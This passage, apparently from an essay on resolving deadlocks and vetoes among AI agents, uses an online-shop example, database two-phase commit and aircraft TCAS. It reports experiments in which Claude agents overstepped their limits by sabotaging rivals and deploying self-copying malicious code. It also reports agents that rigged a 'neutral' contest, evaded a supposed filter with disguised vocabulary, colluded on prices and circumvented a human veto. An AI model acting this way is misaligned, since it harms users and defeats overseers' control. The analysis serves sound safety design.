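2. If a bank would end below zero, remove the last of its payments still in the set.
3. Recalculate the balances and repeat step 2 until no bank is short.
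4. Settle the remaining payments together.

Suppose A also owes 50 to bank D, and this payment is second in A's queue. A would receive 100 and pay 150, leaving it 50 short. The algorithm removes the payment to D, and the other three payments settle.

If A's payment to D comes first in the queue, nothing settles. The algorithm removes A's payment to B, which leaves B short, so it removes B's payment to C. That leaves C short, so it removes C's payment to A, and A can no longer pay D. A strict queue can therefore preserve a gridlock that a different order would clear.

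For a given queue order, the algorithm always finds the largest set of payments that can settle. To see why, suppose some set could settle, and the algorithm is about to remove one of its payments for the first time. The bank making that payment is short. At this point, the bank's outgoing payments are exactly those in the set, and its incoming payments include all those in the set and perhaps more. The bank would therefore be at least as short if only the set settled, which contradicts the assumption that the set could settle.

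This method works for money because a bank only needs its final balance to be high enough. It doesn't work for the coding agent and the test agent, because each needs both the checkout file and the staging server at once. If they swapped, each would hold what the other had held, and both would still be waiting.

Testing and merging changes together works when they depend on each other. Suppose the coding agent has written a new checkout page that needs a new payment function, and the payments agent has written that function in a way that breaks the old page. Each change fails its tests alone, so neither agent can merge first. If the release agent tests and merges the two changes together, both can pass, and neither agent has to discard any work.

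The shop can also break a deadlock by temporarily renting more of the resource the agents need, if it is available to rent. Renting a second staging server for an hour would free both the coding agent and the test agent, and may well cost less than restarting either.

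## What AI agents do when left to settle a conflict themselves

Every recovery method so far relies on something outside the agents, such as a lock manager that compares timestamps, to decide which agent gives way. Without such an arbiter, agents have to settle the conflict themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of how they do this.

### Three copies of one model, three languages

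The experiment used three agents, all copies of the same Claude model, each on its own machine. A fourth machine ran a backend (the part of a service that its users don't see) written in Python. One agent had to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At the start, no agent knew the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

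Only one version of the program could be live, so an agent that succeeded undid the others' work. Repeatedly replacing one another's versions would have been an ordinary livelock, like the shop's dispute over delivery addresses, but the agents could also act against one another directly. All the models soon treated the other agents' interference as deliberate. They shut down rival programs, disabled rival accounts and disguised their own software to protect it. They also deployed malicious code, some of which could copy itself.

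Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | How the conflict ended | Whose instructions survived |
|---|---|---|
| Force | An agent took away the others' access | The winner's user's |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on | The remaining agent's user's |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stop, or on some other way to settle it | Depends on the terms |
| Unsettled | It didn't end within four hours | Nobody's, reliably |

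Mythos 5 did best, reaching a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With 120 episodes per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and the two older models is too large to be due to chance.

When agents give up rather than escalate, which may look like good behaviour, the program goes to whichever agent is least willing to stop. If agents often settled conflicts this way, a user who wanted to win would do best to tell their agent never to back down.

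### Lockouts that became truces

The 98% figure describes only how episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce with them. Anthropic says that Mythos-class models often locked out other agents before resolving the conflict productively, but doesn't give a count, so it's unclear how many of the 118 episodes that ended in a truce were peaceful throughout.

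A temporary lockout can do lasting damage. Suppose the shop's coding agent locked out the security reviewer for an hour, released software to customers, then restored the reviewer's access and apologised. The episode would count as a truce, even though customers would already have been using unchecked software.

One reasoning trace from Mythos Preview shows how an agent can reason its way towards using force. It considered taking away the others' access, which it called "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against an endless war of deployments that would make the live service unusable. The worry about the service was legitimate, and a person under pressure might reason the same way, but the agent could have started more mildly by pausing its own deployments and telling the others why.

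Truces were far more common with the newest model than with the oldest two, so the results don't show that better models behaved worse. Anthropic claims only that Mythos-class models were not strictly better at breaking out of a conflict, and that a model better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner. An agent's skill at locking others out and its readiness to make peace seem to be separate traits that can increase together.

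Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In many of the episodes that ended well, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. One could test it by telling the older models the other agents' tasks at the start. If they still fought, failing to work out the others' goals could not be the main cause.

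### The contest and the users who lost

In many truces, the agents removed their malicious code, left messages explaining the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. Most users would probably accept this outcome. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had itself behaved badly.

In several episodes with Mythos 5, however, the agents settled the matter themselves with a performance contest between the languages. The Rust agent proposed an objective test after reasoning that Rust would probably win, and privately called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral to the other agents. One trace includes a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

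An agent that chooses the test has much the same power as someone who sets an agenda. Suppose the Rust version handles the most requests per second, the Go version is the quickest to build, and the TypeScript version is the easiest for the company's staff to maintain. Each agent's version would then win a different test, so the agents are really competing over which test to use. Agreeing on the test before measuring anything would help less than it seems, because the agents already know roughly what each language is good at.

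Even a fair contest might not test what the users care about. A user may want Go because the whole team knows it, which makes Rust's speed irrelevant. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) makes this its main criticism. Two of the three users lost what they had asked for because the agents made an agreement without them.

Anthropic counts an episode as a truce whether the agents stood down and asked for help, which leaves the decision to the users, or chose a winner, which makes it for them. The 98% truce rate therefore doesn't measure how often the outcome was satisfactory, and a designer who copied this experiment would do better to count the two kinds of truce separately.

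Letting agents settle conflicts themselves has some advantages. A contest is less wasteful than four hours of sabotage, and its results could help the people who eventually decide. Agents that share a workspace also have small conflicts all the time, such as over who uses the server first or what to call a branch, and few users would want a message about each one.

Agents can reasonably settle a conflict without asking their users only if every user can still get what they asked for. An agent can wait an hour for the server and still complete its task, but not if it gives up on Go. Similarly, lawyers can usually agree on a hearing date without asking their clients, but they need the client's consent to settle the case. By this standard, the Mythos 5 agents were entitled to run the contest and report the result, but not to treat it as binding.

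A concession does less harm if someone can reverse it. If the Python program and all three new versions still exist, and the users hear about the contest promptly, they can overrule the result. A concession is more dangerous when the agent making it holds a veto on somebody else's behalf. If the shop's reviewer withdrew a security objection because the coding agent's version had won a speed test, customers would lose a protection that the reviewer had no right to give up.

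### How far the experiment applies elsewhere

The same commentary describes the experiment as closer to a stress test than to normal use. Researchers gave the agents contradictory tasks and full control of the shared machine, two conditions that seldom occur together, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents will fight in practice. The 95% confidence interval for the 98% figure runs from about 94% to just over 99%, but it applies only to repeats of the same artificial situation.

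Still, at least one such conflict has happened by accident. In its system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic describes agents assigned to solve mathematics problems. A fault in the setup sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on how often they could call an outside service. Many killed the others' processes and tried to protect their own. They used disguised names, decoys and background scripts, much as the agents in the experiment did.

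These agents had no contradictory instructions, and each could have solved its problems without stopping the others from solving theirs. Competition for shared resources was enough to start the fight. The agents were running Mythos 5, the model with the 98% truce rate, but Anthropic mentions no truce in its description.

Some of the agents also wrongly assumed that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and killing them for using certain words, so they adopted what they called a "disguised vocabulary". In both cases, agents guessed wrongly at why their work kept failing. A notice listing the other agents in the workspace and their tasks might prevent some of these conflicts, and it would be easy to try.

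Anthropic found only one case of this kind in its monitoring of internal use, and says that such behaviour made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. This suggests that fights have been rare so far, but it is a poor guide to the risk of putting ten agents in one directory, because many of those responses presumably came from agents that had no other agent to fight. A better guide would be the share of shared workspaces in which a fight broke out, which Anthropic doesn't report.

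Another objection is that the three agents in each episode were copies of one model. A truce needs everyone's agreement, so a Mythos 5 agent had the advantage of dealing with two others that were just as ready to make peace. If the other two had been Sonnet 4.6 agents, it might not have got a truce. But copies can also fail together. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. Mixed groups might therefore do better or worse than identical ones, and this experiment can't show which.

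Wide permissions affected the results. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026), Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security company BreachLock, calls conflict "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act on them. Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher at Black Hills Information Security, recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires and having people approve sensitive actions.

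This is good advice, and it would probably have prevented most of the lockouts. It wouldn't have ended the conflict, because an agent that has to move a program to Rust needs permission to deploy the Rust version, and that permission is enough to let it replace someone else's version. Tighter permissions would therefore have left unsettled some conflicts that were instead settled by force. That failure is better for the shop, because the reviewer keeps its veto while the agents loop, and a progress measure can detect the loop.

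Anthropic also mentions no rule telling the agents how to handle another agent with a conflicting task, so the experiment measures their default behaviour. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes parallel copies of Claude that did have a rule for sharing one codebase. Each agent worked in its own isolated copy of the code and claimed a task before starting it by writing a text file in a shared folder. But those agents were dividing up a common project. With claim files, the Rust agent could have found out about the Go agent much sooner, but neither would have learned which language the company wanted.

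### Everyday tasks with several users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, November 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings that come closer to ordinary use. In each, people's agents had to share something, such as a budget or the money for a group food order. The group did worse in all four settings when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

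The agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests and made unsupported claims about other people, although this varied a lot by model and setting. Splitting the work between agents caused trouble even in ordinary tasks such as ordering food. The users were simulated, so the study is artificial in some of the same ways as Anthropic's experiment, but it at least shows that the difficulty isn't confined to Claude.

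The remedies also depended on the setting. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped. For food orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, which fixed more failed orders than running them again. Designers can enforce such a rule in software without relying on an agent's judgement.

The finding that a leader helps seems to conflict with Anthropic's game-building experiment, in which appointing a chief executive made little difference. The commentary on the truces attributes this to the chief executive existing only in the prompt, with no power to cancel work or control a budget. That may well be right, but the tasks were also very different, since building a game takes thousands of decisions and dividing a budget takes only a few.

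### Deferring too readily

There are few clear cases of agents deferring to one another forever. Endless deference is harder to document than overriding, because a killed process leaves a record and waiting may not. Some of the stalls in growing teams may be examples, and in Zhou and colleagues' road-sharing experiment, agents told to be fair left part of the road unused. There is better evidence that agents follow one another when they should object.

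The Mythos 5 system card gives a small example in which a human told a supervising agent and its subagent not to edit a running job. Both agents acknowledged this in writing, but the subagent then treated an instruction from the supervisor as permission to edit the job. The human's veto failed because the two agents had no conflict with each other.

In a much more serious case, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that the agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and that one reasoned it should continue because of "peers doing it". Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models with weakened refusals,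 so other agents might have been quicker to object.

OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them so deferential. Anthropic trained Claude in the opposite direction, to resist hostile agents, and the model then lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed this training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. Anderson concludes that developers have to strike a difficult balance to avoid agents that fight, collude or fail to coordinate at all.

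Collusion can look just like a successful truce because no agent is stuck or fighting, even though buyers bear the expense. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

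Giving way can also lose information. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

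For most of these models, a vote would therefore have been a poor way to settle a dispute in which one agent knew something decisive, such as a security reviewer that had found a flaw. Mythos 5 did best in this experiment and reached the most truces in a separate one, so an agent that is good at making peace does not necessarily drop a sound objection. But neither experiment tested Mythos 5 as a reviewer that had to make peace with its colleagues and still refuse the release.

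## Choosing a tie-break that does not defeat the veto

When two agents want the same server, nearly any tie-break is safe, because the loser can have the server later. Even a crude rule like wait-die is good enough for locks. But if the online shop's security reviewer has refused a release, or hasn't answered, a careless tie-break can end the stall by putting unapproved software on the live site, which removes the protection the veto was meant to give.

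### Five tests

A designer can check a tie-break against five tests:

1. **It does not override a veto that guards against harm.** Overruling the reviewer about the colour of a button is fine, but overruling it about a hole in the login page is not.
2. **Someone can undo it.** A wrong decision does much less damage if the shop can put the old version back in a minute.
3. **Nobody gains by causing the stall.** If an agent does better after a stall than it would from an honest decision, it has a reason to create one.
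4. **All parties work out the same winner.** If two agents each conclude that they have won, both will act, and the result may be worse than the stall.
5. **It acts before the hazard does.** A correct decision about a repair is useless once attackers have already taken the card numbers.

The table applies the tests to a stalled release that the reviewer has not approved:

| Tie-break | Keeps the protective veto? | Can be undone? | Nobody gains from a stall? | Same winner for everyone? | Fast enough? |
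|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on timeout | No | If the release can | No, the requester gains | Yes, with one shared clock | Yes |
| Refusal on timeout | Yes | Yes, by asking again | No, opponents of the release gain | Yes, with one shared clock | Yes, unless delay is the hazard |
| Seniority | Only if the reviewer is senior | If the release can | No, the senior agent gains | Yes, with agreed start times | Yes |
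| Lottery | Half the time | If the release can | No, the weaker case gains | Yes, with one shared draw | Yes |
| Majority override | No | If the release can | No, the majority gains | Yes, once someone counts the votes | If enough agents vote |
| Pre-set order | Yes, if protection ranks first | If the release can | Partly, since the top agent need not compromise | Yes | Yes |
| Arbiter | If the arbiter respects it | If the release can | Depends on the arbiter | Yes, with one arbiter | Only if the arbiter is available |

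None of these passes every test. Whether a decision can be undone depends mostly on the action, so a designer can often improve the whole column by making releases easy to reverse. Refusal has an advantage here because the shop can still approve the release tomorrow.

Breaking ties by seniority or lottery ignores the reason for a refusal. A lottery between the reviewer's no and the coding agent's yes would let through about half of the bad releases the reviewer tried to block. It would also reward an agent with a hopeless case for stalling, since the draw gives it an even chance of winning. The agents also need to see the same draw, because if each draws its own random number, they may disagree about who won.

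A majority override removes the veto whenever the other agents want something badly enough, which is when the veto is most likely to be needed. In Ali's bargaining games, majorities passed 15 deals that made at least one group worse off. An override is still reasonable for decisions that put nobody at risk, such as how many hours a routine release spends on the staging server.

A pre-set order, such as "security before speed, and speed before appearance", comes closest to passing all five. Its main weakness is that someone has to foresee the conflict. The top-ranked agent also has no reason to look for a compromise, and it can block everything if it is confused. An arbiter can examine the reasons on both sides, which the mechanical rules can't do. But an arbiter built on the same model as the coding agent may share its mistakes, and a human arbiter may be unavailable.

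Designers can combine these tie-breaks. The shop could rank security first, have an arbiter settle disputes over whether something is a security matter, and keep the old version live until the arbiter decides.

### What silence should count as

When the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the system has to treat the silence as a yes or a no. Suppose 50 requests time out in a month. One of them would cause a loss of 500 if it went live. The other 49 are good, and delaying each one until a later review would cause a loss of 4.

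- Approving all 50 costs 1 × 500 = 500.
- Refusing all 50 costs 49 × 4 = 196.

Refusal is therefore much cheaper. More generally, let *p* be the share of timed-out requests that are harmful, *L* the loss from each harmful one and *d* the cost of delaying each good one. Approval costs *pL* per request on average, and refusal costs (1 − *p*)*d*. The two are equal when

*p* = *d* / (*L* + *d*) = 4/504 ≈ 0.8%

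So approval is cheaper only if fewer than one timed-out request in 126 is harmful.

The right *p* is the share of harmful requests among those that time out. This can be higher than the share among all requests, because harmful requests are often harder to review. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a month and 5 are harmful. That is 0.5%, which is below the break-even point and would favor approval on timeout. But if 1 of the 5 times out along with 49 of the 995 good ones, the share among timed-out requests is 2%, and approval is the worse choice. The designer needs to check what the timed-out requests contained.

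A single default for all requests is also wasteful. Suppose 30 of the 50 change only the wording of product pages, and 0.1% of such changes are harmful. Approving those 30 costs 15 on average. Refusing the other 20, which carry almost all the risk, costs about 76. The total is about 91, less than half the cost of refusing everything. This works only if requests are sorted reliably, since an agent in a hurry may describe almost anything as a change of wording.

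A backup reviewer may help too. If it costs 1 per request, catches 80% of harmful requests and approves all the good ones, the total falls from 196 to 50 + 100 = 150. A backup that shares the first reviewer's blind spots would catch fewer harmful requests.

The example also counts the delay to each refused request only once. If a delay costs 4 per day and the reviewer has crashed, refusing costs 196 on the first day and 588 by the third, which is more than approving everything would have cost. I take this as a reason to repair the reviewer on the first day, not to switch to approval after three days. Refusal on timeout therefore needs an alarm that alerts someone to make the repair.

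### When someone can cause the timeout

The calculation assumes that the agents can't influence the 2% rate. But under approval on timeout, any agent that can slow the reviewer down can get a release approved. The coding agent could submit a change of 40,000 lines, or send 300 trivial requests just before the one it is trying to get approved. It could also disable the reviewer, much as the agents in Anthropic's conflict experiment shut down one another's programs.

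If an attacker adds ten harmful requests to the 50 and makes them all time out, approving everything leads to a loss of 11 × 500 = 5,500. The loss from refusing everything is still 196, because delaying a harmful request does no damage. The break-even share no longer helps, since the attacker chooses the share after seeing the rule.

If training or a memory of past tasks rewards the coding agent for finished releases, it may find that large changes get through more often than small ones. It would then write larger changes without planning to avoid the reviewer.

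Refusal on timeout can also be exploited, since an agent that wants to block a release can keep the reviewer busy until the request expires. But this does less damage. In this example, a saboteur would have to delay 125 good releases to do as much harm as one bad approval. If a delay did as much harm as a bad release, refusal would lose this advantage.

When agents can cause timeouts, the designer should therefore compare the worst that each default allows per request, 500 against 4, not the average. The system can also make timeouts harder to cause by limiting the size of each request, giving every agent its own share of the reviewer's time, and returning an oversized change to its author without starting the clock. These measures would help even if every agent were honest.

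### Waiting for a lost coordinator

Database engineers have closely studied a case in which neither approval nor refusal is a safe response to silence. It arises in two-phase commit, a procedure for making several databases either all carry out a change or all cancel it. If a customer of the shop buys a lamp for £60, the payments database has to record the payment and the stock database has to remove the lamp.

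1. A program called the coordinator asks both databases whether they can go ahead.
2. A database that can go ahead saves everything it needs to carry out or cancel its part, locks the records and votes yes. Otherwise it votes no.
3. If both vote yes, the coordinator tells both to carry out the change. If either votes no or doesn't answer, the coordinator tells both to cancel.

Each database has a veto until it votes yes. Up to that point, refusal on timeout is safe because nobody has changed anything.

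Silence is much harder to deal with after a yes vote. Suppose the payments database votes yes and then loses contact with the coordinator. It can't safely cancel, because the coordinator may already have told the stock database to remove the lamp. It can't safely go ahead either, because the stock database may have voted no.

The payments database can query the stock database. If the stock database has received the decision, the payments database can follow it. If the stock database hasn't voted yet, it can vote no, and both can cancel. But if it has also voted yes and received no decision, the query doesn't help, since the coordinator may have recorded a decision just before it crashed. Both databases must then wait for the coordinator to return, and so must other sales that need the locked records.

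An operator can end the wait by forcing a database to go ahead or cancel without the coordinator's decision. Engineers call this a *heuristic decision*, because the operator has to guess what the coordinator decided. If the operator cancels the payment but the coordinator had decided to go ahead, the lamp leaves the warehouse without being paid for, and if the operator records the payment but the coordinator had cancelled, the customer pays £60 and receives no lamp.

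The XA standard, published in 1991 by the industry group X/Open and still common in business databases, permits heuristic decisions but notes that they can leave the data inconsistent. When the coordinator returns, a database that acted alone must return a code showing that it went ahead, that it cancelled, that it did some of each, or that the outcome is uncertain. The codes don't prevent the damage, but they show people that a sale needs repair, and a refund or a second invoice may then be enough.

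A heuristic decision is fast, so it passes the fifth test, but it fails the fourth because the databases may end up with different outcomes. It can still be the right choice. If one locked record is blocking every sale in the shop, a £60 mistake may cost much less than another hour of waiting.

Putting a deadline on the yes vote doesn't remove the uncertainty. If the payments database's vote expires at 15:00, the coordinator could decide to commit at 14:59 and its message could arrive at 15:01. By then, the stock database might have removed the lamp. A better remedy is to have several computers share the coordinator's job and agree on each decision using Paxos. The databases then have to wait only if a majority of those computers fail or lose contact.

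AI agents can get into the same position without a database. Suppose the shop and a delivery company agree to switch to a new order format together, and the shop's release agent has promised to switch when the coordinator tells it to. If the instruction doesn't come, the agent can no longer treat the silence as a no, as it could have before it promised. The delivery company may already have switched, so the agent has to find out before it does anything else.

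### A tie-break for aircraft

Aircraft can't wait for a coordinator to come back. Many airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. It first warns the crew about traffic, then, if a collision looks likely, issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

Two aircraft that both climb may still collide, so their TCAS units have to choose opposite directions. Usually one unit chooses first and sends its choice to the other, which takes the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, they break the tie by comparing their transponders' permanent identification numbers, known as Mode S addresses. The aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice.

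This rule does well on the five tests. Both units know both addresses, so they reach the same answer without negotiating, and a pilot gains nothing by provoking a tie. The rule is also fast. The FAA, the US regulator, gives the system's processing cycle as one second.

Most importantly, the rule doesn't override any protection. Both aircraft need to avoid a collision, and either assignment of directions can usually achieve that. But in the shop, either the reviewer or the coding agent may be right about the release, and comparing their serial numbers won't show which.

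If two agents often conflict, permanent numbers would starve the one that loses every tie-break, so wait-die uses the age of each task instead. Aircraft can use permanent numbers with little risk of starvation because the same two seldom meet.

The rule was also awkward when an aircraft needed to change direction later. Engineers had proposed making TCAS reverse its advisories more readily. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, found in its *SIR Final Report* (2004) that this could help in only half of one class of cases, because the aircraft with the lower address controls the choice of directions. In the other half, the aircraft in a position to notice the problem was presumably the one without control. An arbitrary rule picks someone quickly, but not necessarily the party with the best information.

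### Two authorities at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS units, which had issued instructions for one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller had also given the Tupolev's crew a conflicting order.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructs the last minute to the second:

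| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns the Boeing's crew of traffic |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller had noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They obeyed, and kept descending after their TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The Boeing's crew followed their own advisory, which was to descend, so both aircraft were losing height.

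The controller was giving orders without knowing about the advisories. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Tupolev's crew never told the controller about theirs, and the Boeing's crew reported theirs only 13 seconds before the collision.

The Tupolev's crew do not deserve all the blame. The BFU described the rules that should have told them which order to follow as "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The air navigation company had also tolerated having only one controller at work during quiet nights. Better staffing might have prevented the conflict before TCAS had to act.

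The BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure was for a crew to follow the advisory without delay and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid the other aircraft. In this case, the collision came 36 seconds after the Boeing's first advisory.

According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL holds that TCAS advisories outrank everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. This ranking seems a good model for a pre-set order of authority among agents because it has one authority for each kind of emergency and few enough exceptions for everyone to remember.

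Engineers had just seen what could happen when one party disobeyed the system, so they also changed it to cope with crews that disobey. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that version 7.1 of TCAS can reverse its advisories when one aircraft acts against its advisory and both aircraft end up climbing or both descending. A tie-break that works only if everyone obeys it is fragile.

TCAS II version 7.1 also changed some of the wording. Earlier versions could tell a crew to "adjust vertical speed" without making clear which way. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009) lists "wrong way" responses as one of two potential safety problems that version 7.1 was meant to correct. The new instruction was "level off", which the FAA describes as a clearer way to ask for a lower vertical rate. Messages between agents could easily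 have the same fault. For example, two agents told to "resolve the conflict over the payment settings" could make opposite changes, and a specific instruction such as "restore version 12" avoids this.

The same kind of conflict as at Überlingen could easily arise in the shop. Suppose a monitoring program tells the release agent to withdraw a new version because payments are failing, while a planning agent tells the payments agent to adapt its code to that version. If each agent obeys a different authority, the shop ends up with the old website and the new payment code. The designer should decide in advance which instruction takes priority during a failure, give that ranking to every agent, and have each agent announce which instruction it is following.

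### When stopping is dangerous

Refusing on timeout is safe for an ordinary release because the old version keeps working. But suppose attackers are using a flaw in the checkout to steal card numbers, and the reviewer hasn't answered a request to release the repair. Each hour of delay now costs 200, and a harmful repair would still cost 500. Over one hour, approving the repair is cheaper unless more than 200/700, or about 29%, of such repairs are harmful.

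If the shop adopted that rule, however, every agent waiting for approval would have a reason to call its release an emergency repair. It would be safer for the reviewer to approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as switching off the checkout or restoring the last approved version. The release agent could then act at once without anyone overriding a veto. This would stop the leak of card numbers, though the shop would lose some sales.

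In other cases, stopping is itself dangerous. A self-driving car that halts on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer orders to a new database may leave some in the old database and some in the new one. The designer has to choose a safe state for such tasks before they begin, which might be the side of the road for the car, and all the orders back in the old database for the agent.

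A veto on starting a job and a veto on stopping it need different rules. If any one of five agents can block the start, a mistaken objection delays the job. But a veto on stopping lets a single agent keep the job running after the other four have noticed that it is leaking customers' addresses. The agent that objects may well be the one that uses the job's results.

Suppose five agents watch a running job. Each has a 60% chance of noticing if the job is harmful, and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm if it is harmless. If they judge independently, the number of votes needed to stop the job makes a huge difference:

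| Votes needed to stop | Harmful jobs stopped | Harmless jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 4.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | Almost none |

When stopping does little harm, one vote should be enough to stop. If each of five agents has a 60% chance of catching a problem, and their misses are independent, at least one will catch it about 99% of the time. Copies of one model will tend to miss the same problems, so that figure could fall to as little as 60%. Even then, requiring all five votes can't catch more problems than requiring one.

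The effect of silence should also depend on the job. An agent that hasn't received permission to start should not start. If a job is already running and is safe to stop, the designer can require the supervising agent to renew permission every ten minutes, so the job ends if that agent crashes. If stopping is dangerous, the job should move to its safe state when permission expires.

If anyone can stop a job, an agent could sabotage a rival by repeatedly stopping its work. A strict quota on stops would solve this, but an agent that had used up its quota couldn't stop a real leak. I think it is better to require a reason for each stop and have someone examine any agent that often stops harmless jobs. Restarting a job should require the same approval as starting it did. Otherwise, one agent can keep stopping the job while another keeps restarting it, which is a livelock.

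### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for the AI models it develops, published in September 2026, settles some of these conflicts in advance. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model that can't complete a task without breaking the rules must fail the task rather than work around them. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, adds that any violation counts as a failure, and links this to concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to finish its work.

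The draft's pre-set order puts the code first, then the policies of the business operating the model, then the user's preferences. This would settle a dispute between a user who wants a release and an operator who forbids it, but not one between two users of equal rank, such as those in Anthropic's experiment who wanted the same program in different languages.

The draft also treats stopping differently from starting. Models must stay within their permissions for a task, and must "never resist human interruption, override, correction, or shutdown". Any subagent a model delegates work to must follow the same restrictions and obey later instructions to stop. Otherwise, a person could stop the main agent while its subagents kept working.

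One objection is that rules like these will make stalls more common. If a job passes through ten agents, and each independently fails 2% of its tasks because a rule blocks them, about 18% of jobs will fail. Some of those failures will be pointless, because rules are often badly worded and models misread them. The strict gateway in *LoopSkill* is a warning, since the system that used it produced far fewer correct patches than an ordinary coding agent.

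I find the objection convincing about failed tasks but less so about stalls. If an agent fails a task, reports which rule stopped it and releases its locks, the other agents can change the plan. The system stalls if the agent fails silently or keeps its locks. So the rule needs a fairly small addition about how agents should fail.

Allowing workarounds would also make the completion rate misleading. If the coding agent can get past the reviewer by changing a setting, the shop will finish more releases, including some that the reviewer was there to stop.

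Other agents can also exploit a model that reliably gives up. A rival could block it by putting forbidden material in a shared file, such as text that makes a harmless task look like an attempt to write malware. The model would then follow its instructions to fail the task, and the rival would gain from the stall. Microsoft's models would need a way to report suspicious material without abandoning everything connected to it.

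Nobody yet knows how models will behave under the code, because Microsoft hadn't used it in training when it published the draft. Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, reports that the company planned six weeks of public consultation and, towards the end of the year, a revised version that would guide its models from 2027.

The shutdown rule will be hardest to follow when stopping can itself cause harm. An agent halfway through moving customer records can obey an order to stop and still warn that half the records are now in the wrong place, but the warning may come too late to help. Designers can reduce the danger by dividing such work into short steps that each leave the records usable, so that a person can stop the agent between steps.

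## Referring a stall to a human

A person whose approval is needed can hold up AI agents just as another agent can. Suppose the online shop's owner makes the final decision on any release that the security reviewer refuses. The owner belongs in the table of vetoes and in the wait-for graph, with an arrow from every agent that is waiting for the owner's decision. If the owner won't decide without a new test report, and the test agent has paused until the owner decides, the two are deadlocked in the ordinary sense.

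More often there is no cycle to find, because the owner is asleep or has 40 other requests to read.

### When to refer a stall, and what to send

Most stalls over locks don't need a person, because a rule like wait-die can decide which agent gets a resource such as a staging server. Referring a stall to a human makes more sense when resolving it could mean overriding a protective veto, when nobody can undo the decision, when the answer depends on what the users want, or when the agents have repeatedly failed to recover.

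For ordinary decisions, the designer can compare costs. Suppose the agents' own choice would be wrong with probability *q*, and a wrong choice would cost *L*. Asking costs *c* in staff time and *d* for each of the *w* minutes that the agents wait. If the human always chooses correctly, asking is worthwhile when

*qL* > *c* + *dw*

If an agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake that costs 500, the staff time to answer its question costs 2, and each minute of delay costs 0.5, waiting up to 46 minutes for an answer is worthwhile. If the mistake would cost only 100, the limit is 6 minutes. The same question may therefore be worth asking when the queue is short but not when it is long, so agents need to know the current waiting time. This rule shouldn't apply to protective vetoes, or an agent could escape review by making the queue longer.

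The referral should go to a named person who has the power to decide that question. It should contain enough for a decision without further research, for example:

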